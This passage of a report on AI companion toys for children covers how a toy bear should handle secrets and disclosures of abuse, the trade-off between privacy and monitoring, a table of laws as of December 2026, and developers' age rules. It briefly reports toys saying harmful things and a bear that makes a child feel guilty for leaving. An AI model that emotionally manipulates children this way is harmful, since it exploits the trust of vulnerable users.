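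For the matches, the dragon could try the socks first and switch to the direct refusal if she asks again or says "real ones". If she says she has already found them, it should tell her to put them down and call an adult at once. None of the studies described here compared these methods with children, so the order is a judgement. A maker could test the order fairly easily with harmless requests, such as asking a toy for the answer to a riddle.

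### "Can you keep a secret?"

The Korea Daily's *AI toy ban* (2026) lists promises of secrecy among the reasons for New York's ban. These promises are a problem because a child usually asks for one before saying what the secret is. If a six-year-old asks an AI teddy bear, "Can you keep a secret?", the secret could be a surprise birthday card, or it could be that someone is hitting the child. The bear could answer, "I like surprises. But if someone might get hurt, we need a grown-up."

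A child might tell her AI toy bear that she has made her mother a surprise card with a whale on it. The bear can ask what colour the whale is, but it shouldn't mention the card when her mother comes in. Turning off the bear's memory helps, because it can't reveal a card it doesn't remember. But if the manufacturer sends transcripts to a parent's phone, her mother may still read about the card. The bear must therefore never say "I won't tell anyone", even about a card, because the manufacturer may already have shared what the child said.

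A few days later she says she hates her baby brother and that this is a secret too. Many children feel this way at times. The bear can say that babies take up a lot of everybody's time, and suggest telling Dad she would like a turn with him. The software doesn't need to alert anyone. If she says she put a pillow on the baby to make him quiet, the bear should tell her to fetch a grown-up right now, and the software should alert one as well.

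Then she says that a family friend plays a special game with her and that Mummy mustn't know. This needs a different response than the card did, even though she may sound just as cheerful. The bear should not ask what the game is. It could say, "I'm glad you told me. You haven't done anything wrong. Grown-ups shouldn't ask you to keep games secret from Mummy. Let's tell her now." If she is afraid of how her mother will react, the bear should help her choose another adult to tell. It shouldn't return to the dragon game as if nothing had happened, and a trained person should review the exchange promptly.

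The simplest test of whether a secret is harmless is whether it is meant to end. A child who hides a birthday card from her mother will show it to her on the day, while a family friend who asks the child to hide a game wants it kept secret for good. The test isn't perfect, because children also keep many harmless but embarrassing secrets indefinitely, and a toy will sometimes misjudge them. Adam's Law bars a companion from encouraging children to conceal their use of it, but it doesn't directly bar the companion from promising secrecy, and it should.

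### Privacy and safeguarding

Imaginary friends give children complete privacy, which is why the boy in Mashhad trusted his with secrets. Nobody can use imaginary friends to detect abuse, but few people would consider this a reason to forbid them.

An AI toy can't offer the same privacy as an imaginary friend while its maker processes what the child says. The University of Cambridge recommends limiting how far toys encourage children to confide in them, which seems the right place to start. However, a child may still tell a toy a secret unprompted, and the toy can respond. Software that runs inside the toy and deletes the audio immediately would protect a child better than a policy about recordings on a company's computers, but nobody outside the home could then review an alarm.

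The easiest safeguard is to send parents every transcript. This changes little for a three-year-old who plays in the living room, where an adult can hear the conversation anyway. For a ten-year-old, it is closer to reading her diary. She will probably stop confiding in the toy once she finds out, and if she doesn't know, the toy has misled her. Britain's Children's Code, the data regulator's code for online services that children are likely to use, requires an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring a child, which is a good rule for toys everywhere.

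A reasonable compromise for children of about six and over is to save no ordinary conversations, alert an adult only about a short list of dangers, and tell the child beforehand what is on the list. This will miss some children whom full transcripts would have helped, but it will spare many others from having their private remarks shared with the family. Families can also keep an ordinary stuffed toy that the child can talk to without being monitored.

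### The law in December 2026

| Place | Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243 (2025) | Requires a suicide protocol, and tells known minors that they are talking to an AI | In force |
| California | SB 1119, Adam's Law | Sets the limits described above for under-18s | Signed September 10, 2026; main duties from July 1, 2027 |
| California | SB 867 | Bans making and selling toys with companion chatbots for under-16s | Signed September 10, 2026; runs from January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2031 |
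| New York | Chatbot toy ban | Bans making and selling them for children of 12 and under | Signed November 24, 2026; starts February 22, 2027 |
| US Congress | GUARD Act | Would ban AI companions for minors | Cleared a Senate committee on April 30, 2026 |
| US Congress | Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Would order a study and a plan | Cleared a Senate committee on August 5, 2026 |
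| US Congress | AI Children's Toy Safety Act | Would ban chatbots in children's toys | Introduced in the House on April 20, 2026 |
| European Union | Toy Safety Regulation | Makes toymakers assess risks to mental as well as physical health | Adopted in 2025; applies from August 2030 |
| China | Rules on human-like AI services | Draft asked for guardians' consent to emotional companionship for minors, and a reminder after two hours' use | Draft published in December 2025 |
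| United Kingdom | Toy safety and data protection law | Covers physical hazards and children's data | In force, with no ban on AI toys |

GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the definitions in California's toy ban, under which a toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The word "marketed" should cover the toy that Amazon listings promoted for three-year-olds while giving its age setting as 16 to 18. A bear that appears only as a cartoon on a tablet isn't a toy under this definition, so it stays legal, subject to the limits in Adam's Law. Those limits should also apply to AI toys that families already own, if the maker still runs the service for children in California.

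Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Adam's Law deletes that law's special duties towards known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027. Most of the replacements begin six months later, so there may be a gap in protection. Independent safety audits, one of the stronger checks, are due by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million a year are exempt until 2032. This exemption will cover most specialist makers of AI companions.

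Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. If a bear makes a child feel guilty about leaving, that guilt would seldom meet the standard.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul said some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The state's ban on AI toys comes too late for this year's holiday shopping (Slashdot, 2026, *New York Bans AI Toys For 5 Years*). TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a description of the covered toys as ones that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids". If the law itself includes the internet condition, it might not cover a toy whose model runs entirely inside it.

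A pause is most useful if somebody studies the toys during it. California's ban does not require any research. According to The Toy Association's summary, written before the New York bill became law, the bill would set up a committee in four years to assess the long-term effects on children. By then, there may be few children in the state with new AI toys for the committee to study.

Congress has two AI toy bills with almost the same name. *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, 2026) describes a national ban. *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026) describes a bill that would have the National Academies study the toys and two federal agencies write a plan. One of those agencies, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, has told Congress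 that it has no explicit authority over mental or emotional harm. American toy safety law can therefore deal with physical hazards, such as a bear's loose eye, more easily than with emotional ones, such as a bear that begs a child to stay. The new EU regulation handles emotional harm better, but it won't apply for at least three years.

The GUARD Act passed its committee unanimously (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but civil liberties groups call its language too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). A milder Senate proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would give parents control through family accounts and ban targeted advertising to minors (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). The House passed its own package of online safety measures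 in June, but several senators consider it "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). None of these bills appears to have become law by early December.

### What AI developers allow

OpenAI bars under-13s from ChatGPT. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should avoid romantic role play with teenagers, encourage support from people offline and not help teenagers hide unsafe behaviour from their carers. Lecher reports that OpenAI also supported Adam's Law. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude apps to be at least 18, but lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended it for them.

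These age rules mostly apply to the account holder. When a four-year-old talks to a toy bear that runs on an OpenAI model, the toymaker holds the account with OpenAI, and her parents hold one with the toymaker. Principles for teenagers don't cover her either, so her protection depends on what the model's developer requires of the toymaker and whether it checks. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker only after PIRG had published its tests. A developer that sells its model to toymakers could ask for test results before a toy goes on sale.
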